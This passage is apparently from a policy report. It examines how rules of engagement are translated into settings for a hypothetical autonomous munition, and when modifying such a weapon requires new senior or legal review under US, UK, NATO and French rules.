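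"Hostile intent" is much harder. The handbook defines it as the threat of an imminent use of force and tells forces to consider both capability and intention. It lists signs such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range and illuminating someone with radar, but Cole and colleagues warn that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent exists. For example, the handbook lists radar illumination both as a sign of hostile intent and as a step that friendly forces may take to find out what another party intends. A fire-control beam can be the last step before a missile launch or a way of testing how the other side reacts. The sensor registers a beam in both cases, so a person has to use intelligence, the political situation and the other side's recent behaviour to work out which it is.

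*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of ways to build ethical limits into machines, reaches a similar conclusion about the law of war. A system that satisfies a constraint on what must never happen is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. But distinguishing military from civilian targets and weighing civilian harm against military gain are hard to assess, and therefore hard to write as constraints. The certainty also covers only the condition as the programmer wrote it, so a munition certain to stay outside a set of coordinates could still enter a village if the coordinates don't cover all of it.

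No major public text appears to name the person who converts rules of engagement into a weapon's settings, or to require a second person to check the conversion. The Sanremo handbook suggests that a planning cell led by operations staff draft the rules, with legal and policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyber operations. The list includes no engineer and nobody who knows how the weapon's settings work. The handbook includes model cards that summarise the rules for soldiers, but no equivalent for machines. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement. This makes them answerable for the result, but the directive does not assign any of them the task of converting the rules.

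The closest provision is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). Paragraph 174 states that fitting AI into a wider system "may require" an assessment of its effect on operational authorities and rules of engagement. This is advice about how the AI affects the rules, and it does not call for anyone to confirm that the AI's settings match them. Secret national procedures may well go further, and a competent unit would check the settings anyway.

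Even the handbook's sample messages contain the kind of error that such a check should catch. The opening paragraph of the sample authorisation grants rule 20 C, which was already in force. The commander had asked for 20 D, which the list further down correctly grants. An officer who noticed the mismatch would call to check. Software that took its settings from the opening paragraph would leave the new permission switched off, and with two other rule numbers the same error could switch on a permission that nobody had approved.

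*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes putting a lawyer at this point. In its architecture, computers execute rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as legal clauses, after a legal officer has reviewed them. For designated kinds of attack, the system would need an "allow" verdict from a separate legal interlock for each designated officer, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and its worked example of a mission plan is for a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise. A lawyer's review would close part of the gap, but a lawyer can confirm that a clause expresses the rule without knowing whether the radar receiver can measure what the clause refers to.

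The *Operational Law Handbook* urges lawyers and operators to "speak the same language" when they write rules. With a weapon like the munition, engineers need to be in that conversation too. Soldiers learn their rules through scenarios, and the staff could use scenarios to check the weapon's settings. The lawyer and the commander could write 20 or 30 short cases and decide which ones the rule permits. The engineer would then run the same cases through the proposed settings. If the answers differ in any case, either the setting is wrong or the rule is unclear, and the staff can find out which before launch.

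### Request 2: attack any enemy radar

The commander wants to drop the condition that a mobile air-defence radar must have tracked friendly aircraft, but the request's name, "any enemy radar", is broader than that. Someone who took it literally would also add coastal and airport radars, which are outside the munition's approved use.

The existing rule was harder to code than it looks. A search radar sweeps across every aircraft in range, while a tracking radar follows a particular one. Whoever built the restricted mode had to decide how many seconds of following count as tracking, how old a record of tracking may be, and how to recognise the same radar after its crew has moved it. If the record lasts for an hour, the munition would fail to attack most of the radars the rule allows it to attack, but if it lasts for a month, the munition might attack the wrong vehicle.

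The request would also change why a radar can be attacked. The radar would be a target because it belongs to the enemy's armed forces, rather than because of its conduct, so a senior official must first have declared those forces hostile. If that has happened, the combatant commander may be able to approve the change; otherwise the request has to go higher. In a NATO operation, it would go to the council, unless the council has already authorised the rule and a commander below it has withheld it.

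A well-drafted request would name the exact class of radar, the area, the required means of identification and the old restriction that it cancels. The work then divides as follows:

| Part of the new rule | What a setting can hold | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Enemy" | Signals and shapes of radars that the enemy operates | Whether a neutral or friendly force nearby uses the same model |
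| "Mobile air-defence radar" | A library entry and a minimum recognition score | Whether the score is high enough for this area |
| "In the area" | The corners of the box | Who else is inside it tonight |
| "Identified by two means" | A requirement for both a signal and an image | Whether decoys could imitate both |
| Military advantage | No reliable setting | Whether destroying these radars still helps the operation |
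| Harm to civilians | A minimum distance from mapped buildings | Whether the expected harm would be excessive |

People have to make the judgements in the right-hand column before launch, for every radar the munition might find in the box. This is harder than judging one radar at a time, which is a good reason to keep the box small and the search short. The handbook's targeting checklist ends with a duty to keep monitoring and reassess if circumstances change. For this munition, that means someone must watch the area during the search and be ready to abort the search.

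The munition may not need modification. Its approved use covers mobile air-defence radars and does not require that they have tracked anyone. If testers have already examined a mode without the tracking condition, the operator can select it as soon as the new rule arrives. Otherwise, the unit has to wait for more tests.

The tests matter because the tracking condition also filters out mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that the recognition model mistakes 20 out of every 1,000 harmless transmitters for air-defence radars, and that only 2 of those 20 are also on the record of radars that tracked friendly aircraft. The munition could wrongly attack 2 in 1,000 under the old rule and all 20 under the new one. The rate of possible mistakes would be ten times higher, even though nobody had changed the recognition model. The commander should ask for the real figures before sending the request,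 and the headquarters that approves it should see them.

The existing rule stays in force until a request to change it is answered. Crews may still defend themselves, so a crew may be able to attack a radar that is guiding a missile towards its aircraft. Whether it may do so to protect another nation's aircraft depends on its national law and the rules for that operation.

### NATO's AI principles and review board

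Nations own most of the weapons that NATO uses, so the alliance can authorise the use of force but can seldom authorise a modification to a weapon. When governments lend forces to NATO, they hand over operational command or operational control but keep full command. A NATO commander can therefore tell a British unit where to search, but cannot tell the British to retrain the recognition model in the unit's weapon. The systems NATO itself owns are mostly for surveillance and command, such as its radar aircraft, large reconnaissance drones and version of the Maven Smart System.

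Owning a system does not always give an ally technical control over it. Some allied F-35 squadrons, for example, use mission data made in Florida. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, describes the adoption of military AI among European members as uneven and argues that they need to be able to use it without the United States. After a council decision, one ally may therefore be able to change its software within days, while another has to ask a foreign supplier.

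NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Members have made a political commitment to develop and deploy AI in line with them, with no penalty for a member that ignores it. The principles extend to systems already in service, since the 2021 text on reliability calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. They do not specify which changes require a new test, or who must approve one.

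The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is supposed to turn the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO, the people who run its internal AI projects must periodically assess their own compliance, and will have to meet a certification standard "once issued". Members may use the board's tools for national projects, but the board has no role in approving changes to their weapons. Even inside NATO, a self-assessment could come months after an update, because the board's published terms do not require a new one when a system is modified.

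NATO's AI certification standard is late. Work began in February 2023 and was due to finish that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence still described it as under development, and NATO does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. It is meant to be a process standard, so it would be used to assess how a project manages its AI, not to certify each new version of a model.

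Allied commanders work under national policies that describe the human role differently. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares them. The American directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO calls for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026) also offers commanders practical guidance. It explains what AI can and cannot do for a headquarters and treats it as support for human decisions, but it gives nobody the power to approve or refuse a change.

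### Britain: who owns the risk, and what reopens the assessment

British policy is much more specific about changes in service. JSP 936 applies to weapons and to decision-support software, from concept to disposal. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its projects have proper assurance. All of them have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, an account of the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each system keeps a risk owner under the ministry's normal procedures, so the officer does not personally own every risk. The risk owner must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

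The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. The major organisations can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to department-level oversight, for example by the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, and in exceptional cases to ministers. AI used to apply force gets special attention, but under the policy not every such system automatically goes to ministers.

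Several kinds of change oblige people to look at a system again:

| Change | What JSP 936 requires |
|---|---|
| The scope or outputs change enough to suggest a different level of risk | A new ethical risk assessment, which determines who must approve |
| The context of use changes | A new look at how people control the system and who is accountable |
| A team reuses or retrains a model | The risk owner must understand its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses |
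| Engineers update the AI, for example with new training data | Tests of both the old and the new behaviour |
| Engineers make a substantial change to the host system, such as its processor or operating system | A demonstration that the AI still performs satisfactorily |
| The system moves from development to operational use, or between organisations | The new senior officer must understand and accept the risk |
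| The system behaves outside acceptable bounds | Withdrawal from use until the appropriate level has reviewed it |

This list does not include a change in the rules of engagement. If the invented munition were British, request 2 would still probably count as a new context of use, because the munition would attack radars it previously had to leave alone. Someone would then have to re-examine how people control it. The request might also require a new risk assessment, depending on how much it changed the risk. The tenfold rise in possible mistakes in the example above would be a strong argument for one.

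Buying the munition from an American company would not remove these duties. The senior officer, through delegates, must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, including when Britain trains it further. The requirement is weaker when Britain gives its AI to an ally. The officer "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" about how the ally will use it, and JSP 936 uses "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations.

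The Ministry of Defence admits that the policy is partly an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it came out. Teams that cannot yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. For older systems, teams should meet the requirements as far as possible and manage the additional risk where they cannot. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since produced a practitioner's handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon describes it as built around the life of a system, with risks that people must manage continuously.

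### France: the command sets the rules for each mission

France starts with the mission rather than the risk, as Britain does. The French Defence Ethics Committee's guidelines include the rules of engagement in the mission framework, which only the chain of command may change.

Under these guidelines, request 2 would need an explicit decision by the chain of command, even if the operator could make the change by selecting another mode. The guidelines come closer than the British policy to treating a change of rules as a change to the weapon's task. However, they are only advice, and they make the command responsible for the framework without specifying who converts the rules into settings or who checks the result.

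## Deciding whether a modified weapon needs new senior approval

Request 2 concerned radars that the munition's approval already covers. Request 3 adds launcher trucks and the edge of a town, which the approval does not cover, and new rules of engagement cannot extend it. Someone has to decide whether the changed munition must go back to the senior officials who approved the original. The test for this is spread over several paragraphs of Directive 3000.09 and a flow chart.

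### Five questions

Put in order, the test in the Department of Defense directive comes down to five questions:

1. Does the directive cover the system? It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance and anything that is not a weapon (paragraph 1.1.b). An unarmed scout drone is therefore outside the directive until someone fits a warhead to it.
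2. Does it have any mode in which people intend it to work as an autonomous weapon? One such mode is enough, even if crews normally use another. A weapon with no such mode needs no senior review (1.2.d.(1)).
3. Is its intended use exempt? Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt because of how forces use them (1.2.d.(2) to (4)).
4. Have the senior officials approved it before? If not, it needs their review, even if it is only a modification of an old weapon that was not autonomous (1.2.c.(1) and 4.1.b).
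5. Does the modified version still fall within that approval? It needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so as to fall outside what the officials approved (1.2.c.(2) and 4.1.a).

A weapon that needs no senior review still needs testing and a legal review.

The exemptions do not cover every defensive weapon, and their conditions differ. One covers weapons that defend bases and crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, such as Aegis when it fires at incoming missiles. It requires that an operator supervise the weapon, that the targets be equipment, that the defence be local, and that the attack be too fast or too large for people to handle one target at a time. The exemption for weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels also requires a supervising operator and equipment as targets,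 but it does not mention local defence or the kind of attack. Read literally, it might exempt a supervised gun that "defends" a drone boat in an enemy harbour by firing at every vessel that approaches, although the same gun on a crewed ship would have to meet the stricter conditions.

The last exemption covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that chooses which enemy drones to disrupt. The exemption applies even if no operator supervises the system.

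### Two rounds of approval, and the waiver

A weapon that needs senior review normally goes through two rounds. The owning organisation sends its request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. All three officials in each round must approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon. They have to verify different things each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
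|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | The design keeps the weapon within the intended limits | No separate item |
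| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and planned use take it into account | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design reduces them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Tests | There are plans for them | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| AI principles | There are plans to follow them | The intended use is consistent with them |
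| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Officials examine plans in the first round and evidence in the second. The second round also covers risks to civilians, because the officials must verify that people can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war. But only the first round has a separate item for the risk to non-targets, which is the main concern in request 3.

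A modification can miss the first review, which is due before formal development. In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Engineers who change the software of a weapon already in service may pass neither point. The directive requires both reviews for a substantially modified weapon, but does not specify when the first is due if there is no formal development. A careful owner would ask for it before paying for the work.

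The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (4.2). Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. A theatre commander is not one of them, so the commander who made request 3 would have to persuade one of the four to ask. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last. The waiver lifts only the requirements of section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

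### Request 3: add launcher trucks and the edge of a town

The first four questions are easy to answer for the invented munition. It is a weapon, it works autonomously, it hunts for targets instead of defending a base or vehicle, and senior officials have approved it before. Everything depends on the fifth:

| Feature | Original approval | Request 3 | Does it differ substantially? |
|---|---|---|---|
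| Targets | Mobile air-defence radars | Launcher trucks as well | Yes |
| Environment | Open desert | The edge of a town | Yes |
| Algorithms | A model that compares signals and shapes with the library | Perhaps the same model with new library entries, perhaps a retrained one | Depends on the engineering |
| Missions | Protecting aircraft from air defences | The same | Probably not |
| Expected countermeasures | Those expected in the desert, such as decoy radars | Hiding trucks among houses and civilian lorries | Probably |

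Either of the first two rows is enough to require new senior review of the munition. The owning organisation must request one review before development and another before fielding. Until both succeed, the munition must not be used to attack the trucks or search beside the houses.

A launcher truck is a different target from a radar, even if both belong to the same air-defence battery and destroying either serves the same purpose. A munition can detect a radar by its transmissions, but a launcher truck may transmit nothing. The munition would then have to recognise the truck by shape alone, and from above it may look much like a lorry carrying pipes.

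Searching near the town makes this worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that the munition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking each civilian lorry for a launcher. If it passes 3 lorries in a desert search, it will make a mistake in about 3 of every 1,000 searches. If it passes 150 in a search near the town, it will make at least one mistake in about 140 of every 1,000, assuming that it examines every lorry and that its mistakes are independent. The recognition model would be equally good in both places, but the evidence that satisfied the reviewers came from the desert and is of very little use for judging a search beside houses.

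The commander might split the request, asking to attack trucks only in open desert, which would avoid the houses, and only radars at the edge of the town, which would avoid the new targets. Each half still crosses a limit in the approval, so both need the review, although the desert half would probably be easier to approve. In the meantime, forces could attack the trucks with a semi-autonomous missile if an operator selects each truck and the rules of engagement allow it.

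Whether the change needs new approval depends heavily on how the original approval was worded. If the officials had approved attacks on "mobile air-defence systems in arid terrain", the owner could argue that the trucks were already covered. The houses would still be a problem, and testers would still have to check whether the munition can recognise a truck. An approval that names exact targets and terrain leaves less room for argument, but it also means that more changes need new senior approval.

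Even without new signatures, the operator could extend the box to the houses and look for radars there. Paragraph 2.12.c is meant to stop this by requiring the combatant commander to prevent unapproved uses. It covers employing a weapon as well as modifying it, so a new use can break the rule even if the weapon hasn't been modified. But the commander is several headquarters above the operator, and the operator has probably never seen the approval, so its limits have to reach the operator through orders, training or the control station.

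### A ship's defences turned to attack

A destroyer captain who uses automatic defences against missile launchers along an enemy coast loses the exemption, as in the Aegis example. The combatant commander must stop this use until the senior officials approve it, even though the weapon, crew and software are unchanged and an operator can still stop each engagement.

The officials have never had to review the system, because its defensive use is exempt. There is no previous approval to compare the new use with, so it does not matter whether the new use differs "substantially" from the old one. Years of reliable defensive service would help the owner make a case, but would not replace the review.

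Deciding what counts as an attack in progress is harder. Suppose 30 small armed boats gather 15 kilometres from the ship and have not yet turned towards it. If the captain waits until they do, the exemption fits well, since 30 boats at once are a good example of a saturation attack. If the system opens fire while they are still gathering, the captain would have to argue that the attack had already begun. The exemption is also for "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and the directive does not explain how that applies to a boat with a crew. It refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the definition of the term.

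The exemption includes networked defence, so a system on one vessel can protect another crewed vessel from the same missile attack without new senior approval.

### A switch that removes the operator

The second hard case is a weapon that can already do more than its owner intends. Suppose a missile finds possible targets and waits for an operator to select one, but its software has a setting that skips the wait. While the setting is off and nobody intends to use it, the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Once a force intends to use the missile with the setting on, it becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the review unless the new use is exempt.

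The size of a modification does not affect whether it needs new senior approval. Changing one value in a configuration file can require two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Rewriting half the code of a semi-autonomous missile requires none, provided that an operator still selects every target.

This case is more likely to arise from a setting for lost communications. If the data link fails after the operator has selected a tank, the missile can continue to that tank and remain semi-autonomous. If it is set to attack any tank it finds after the link fails, it has an autonomous mode. The directive has no exception for rarely used modes, even if commanders expect to need this one in only one flight in a hundred.

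The switch also weakens the first round of review, which is supposed to catch a bad design before engineers build it. An owner can buy a missile with such a switch for semi-autonomous use, skip the review, and ask for approval of the other mode, which is already built, only when a war makes it attractive. This need not involve bad faith, since a manufacturer may sell one product to customers with different rules. But if the owner doesn't plan to use the setting, it would be sensible to have the contractor remove or lock it.

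### Who decides what counts as substantial

The directive does not define "substantially", and it gives no percentage, examples or list of changes that always or never qualify. The flow chart does little to clarify the term, because its first box repeats the question of whether the system is "not substantially different" from what the officials approved.

People could reasonably disagree about whether a munition needs new approval when it gets a new recognition model for the same radars. One could argue that it does, because algorithms are on the directive's list and the whole model is new. One could also argue that the munition remains within the scope of the existing approval, because it still attacks the same radars in the same desert. The text supports both readings, since it requires a difference that is substantial and also puts the weapon outside that scope. A workable test is whether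 the approvers' reasons still hold. If they relied on an error rate measured with the old model, the owner needs at least to show that the new model's error rate is no higher.

Small changes can also add up. An owner might extend the munition's terrain from open desert to desert with scattered farms, then to irrigated fields, then to a village. Each step looks small compared with the one before. The directive handles this well because its standard for comparison is the weapon the officials approved, not the previous version. Someone has to keep the original description and check every change against it, but the directive does not explicitly assign this task to anyone.

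The organisation that owns a modified weapon is the first to judge whether it needs senior approval, because it must submit any weapon that does. It has reasons to conclude that approval is not needed, since its programme office has a schedule, its users want the change, and the review has no deadline. But it also knows the weapon best, and most changes will be too minor to justify review by three senior officials. If every update needed their approval, forces would probably save up fixes and use old software in the meantime.

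Acquisition rules must require officials to document a finding that a weapon falls into an exempt class (2.2.b), preferably once before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require similar documentation for a finding that a modified weapon is still covered by its earlier approval. That second finding may be harder to make, yet it could leave much less of a record for inspectors.

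An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval. Its members come from the offices of the reviewing under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the chief operational tester and the Joint Staff. It advises only when representatives of the weapon's owner ask. The directive lists the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities as the organisations that may do so. Theatre commanders are not on the list, so a commander who suspects that an update requires new approval would have to ask through an organisation that is.

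The review still has value because paragraph 2.12.c separately requires combatant commanders to stop unapproved uses. But if the owner tells a commander that a change is minor, the commander has few ways to check. A simple fix would be to require a short written finding for each change to one of the five features, with a copy to the working group. The group could then ask for only the cases that worried it.

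### What outsiders know about the review

Little public evidence shows how the Pentagon applies these rules, and officials have become less open since the 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon and did not explain why. A senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that "we have started that process" but the details were classified. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

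The 2019 statement may simply mean that American forces had only exempt air defences and semi-autonomous weapons, so nothing needed the review. A second possibility is that programme managers thought autonomous weapons were banned, and so could have kept an operator in their designs and never applied for review. A former official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed the old text prohibited such weapons. A third possibility is that owners classified weapons as exempt when they were not. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without seeing the decisions that a weapon did not need review.

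The misunderstanding persists. The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without a human operator in the loop, but in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. If an official speaking for the department can make this mistake, a programme office deciding whether it has an autonomous weapon may too.

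Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the current directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and argued that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article, also reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. It attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment.

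Human Rights Watch has since become more pessimistic. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that the Pentagon rejected limits the AI company Anthropic had set on military use, including for fully autonomous weapons, and takes this as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The dispute was about contract terms, so it is indirect evidence of how three officials would treat a modified munition. But it shows that the Pentagon objects to a supplier setting such limits, which makes the Pentagon's own review more important.

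The Pentagon says in its defence that the directive lets it build autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law" if it needs them. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that officials are always evaluating which reviews a potential system requires. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the emerging capabilities office, described the working group as a "clearing house" for people unsure whether their system falls under the process, and said many such conversations were going on. This suggests that owners do ask for advice, though it doesn't show how many fail to ask.

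### The ordered update

The rules may soon change, since the update ordered by the June 2026 White House memorandum is overdue. Section 3(a) of the memorandum does not mention the senior review. The updated rules must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit a wider policy that calls for both removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and testing rigorously. A drafter could use the aim of rapid deployment to shorten the list of changes that need approval, or the aim of rigorous testing to make the list clearer.

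In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, questioned whether anyone could analyse the risks to American troops within 90 days and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that would lead a host country to withdraw access to bases or airspace. He asked for answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons and thinks the present text can adapt to new technology. He would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

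The Pentagon left the 2012 edition largely unchanged for a decade, but yearly reviews are now planned. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, which is a good argument for frequent reviews. But they would create a new problem for owners, because a weapon that nobody has changed could need approval if next year's text narrows an exemption or adds to the five features. Owners will need to record which edition they applied, and the Pentagon will need to decide whether old approvals remain valid.

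According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write parts of the existing review process into law. If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review simply by issuing a new directive. The draft would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reviewers of a modified weapon could then see what had gone wrong with the original. The chief operational tester would do much of the checking, but the Pentagon had proposed to cut the tester's budget by two-thirds.

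The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the department extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Liang said the Senate committee's provisions face an uncertain path through the full Congress.

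### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Three laws already require the secretary of defense to inform the defence committees. The bill text in DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) would require a briefing to the committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. The briefing would not necessarily make the new text public.

Another law requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. The law, reproduced as *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, also applies to any successor to the directive. Forces could therefore use a weapon under a waiver for up to 30 days before Congress heard about it.

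The broadest duty is to report annually, with the first report due by the end of 2025 and the requirement lasting until the end of 2029. According to AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those with waivers, those under review and those that failed to get approval. A later amendment added legal reviews to the last three lists. The report must be unclassified but may have a secret annex. The Congressional Research Service described the official silence in March 2026, about three months after the first report was due.

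Under these laws, Congress would learn most of what happens to a weapon after its owner applies for review. If the owner of the invented munition decided that the launcher-truck change was minor, there would be no application, waiver or refusal to list. The munition would already be on the list of approved weapons, perhaps with the date of its original approval. The report might include a legal review of the modification if that review was still under way when officials wrote the report. Otherwise, the committees would have to think to ask whether the munition had changed since its approval.

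### If the user also owns the weapon

At present, the commander who wants the trucks attacked cannot decide that the change is minor, because the unit and the programme office belong to different chains of command. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring the two together. When Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Under its November memo, which Vincent obtained, the team has until 31 December to confer with Congress about acquisition and "service-like" authorities, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander.

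"Service-like" means that the command would have some powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. How many is undecided, and the effect on request 3 depends on which ones it gets. If the command both owned the munition and directed its use, the same four-star officer would be responsible for requesting the change and judging whether it needed review. The senior officials could refuse the change only if the request reached them. A command for autonomous weapons would presumably have to make that judgment much more often than Special Operations Command, which already has both roles.

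There is a good case for joining the two roles. A programme office that works beside the unit would know about the trucks and the houses from the start, and could tell the commander within hours that the approval did not cover them. It would also notice sooner if crews began using a weapon in ways nobody had reviewed. Much of the delay between owners and users comes from passing messages between organisations and does not protect anyone.

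The command may not direct many operations itself. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would create a robotics and autonomous systems command that employs its forces "through other combatant commands". A theatre commander would then still use the munition, while the new command trained its crews and perhaps owned it. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command. If the services keep their programme offices, ownership might hardly change. The role of the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, whose creation Williams reported in July, also has to be settled.

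Paragraph 2.9 of the present directive places the owner's duties on the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities, but not on the new command. These duties include testing, legal review and submitting weapons for senior approval. If Hegseth delegated acquisition powers to the new command without amending the paragraph, its commander would clearly have a combatant commander's duty not to use or modify weapons without approval, but it would be less clear who had to apply for that approval. The overdue update is an obvious place to add the command. It could also require the working group, rather than the command, to decide whether a change to one of the command's weapons is substantial.

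## Legal review of a modified weapon

Air defences and semi-autonomous missiles that are exempt from senior review still need a legal review, in which a lawyer decides whether forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. Request 3, for the trucks and the town, needs both senior and legal review. Request 4, for nightly retraining, is harder to review legally because the weapon may change again before the lawyer finishes.

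### Article 36 and the American duty

The international duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A method is a way of fighting, so a new tactic with an old weapon can also need review. The article does not set a procedure or require a state to publish its findings.

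Every NATO member except the United States and Turkey has joined the protocol, but membership does not reliably show whether a state has an effective review procedure. Ukraine's delegate points out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, that some parties have no procedure, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones.

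The United States is one of the states outside Additional Protocol I that have a procedure for reviewing weapons. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the country has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol, and that Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's basic rule on acquisition, requires the review today. Article 36 of the protocol does not mention modification, but paragraph 2.9.c of Directive 3000.09 extends the US duty to any "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

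The American duty is narrower in another respect. The U.S. Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that its policy does not specifically require review of new methods of warfare. The department cited the 2003 edition of Directive 5000.01, which it has since replaced, so practice may have changed.

Lawyers under a service's judge advocate general, its most senior military lawyer, usually carry out the legal review. If the weapon also needs senior review, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legal review (paragraph 2.6 of the U.S. Department of Defense directive). The legal review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

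### What the lawyer asks

American reviewers start with three questions. Does a treaty or another rule specifically ban this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers? Does this kind of weapon cause unnecessary suffering? And is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning forces cannot aim it at a military target?

The munition carries an ordinary explosive charge, so the first two questions are easy. The third depends on how well its recognition model works, which a lawyer cannot judge by reading the design. The lawyer needs test results, a description of where the tests took place, and the instructions that operators will follow. Because the munition selects its own targets, its legal review depends on measurements that may go out of date, whereas a rifle's review can remain valid for decades.

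The lawyer assesses the weapon's normal and expected use, not every possible misuse, and may attach conditions. The lawyer might find, for example, that forces can lawfully use the munition against mobile air-defence radars in open desert, provided that intelligence staff have checked for civilian radars with similar signals inside the box. That condition becomes one of the approved limits. The commander decides separately, with advice from a staff lawyer, whether a particular attack is lawful.

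### When a modification needs a fresh review

The best-known international guidance is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). It calls for review of an existing weapon when a modification alters its function, and of any weapon modified after passing a legal review. In the second case, it sets no minimum size for the change.

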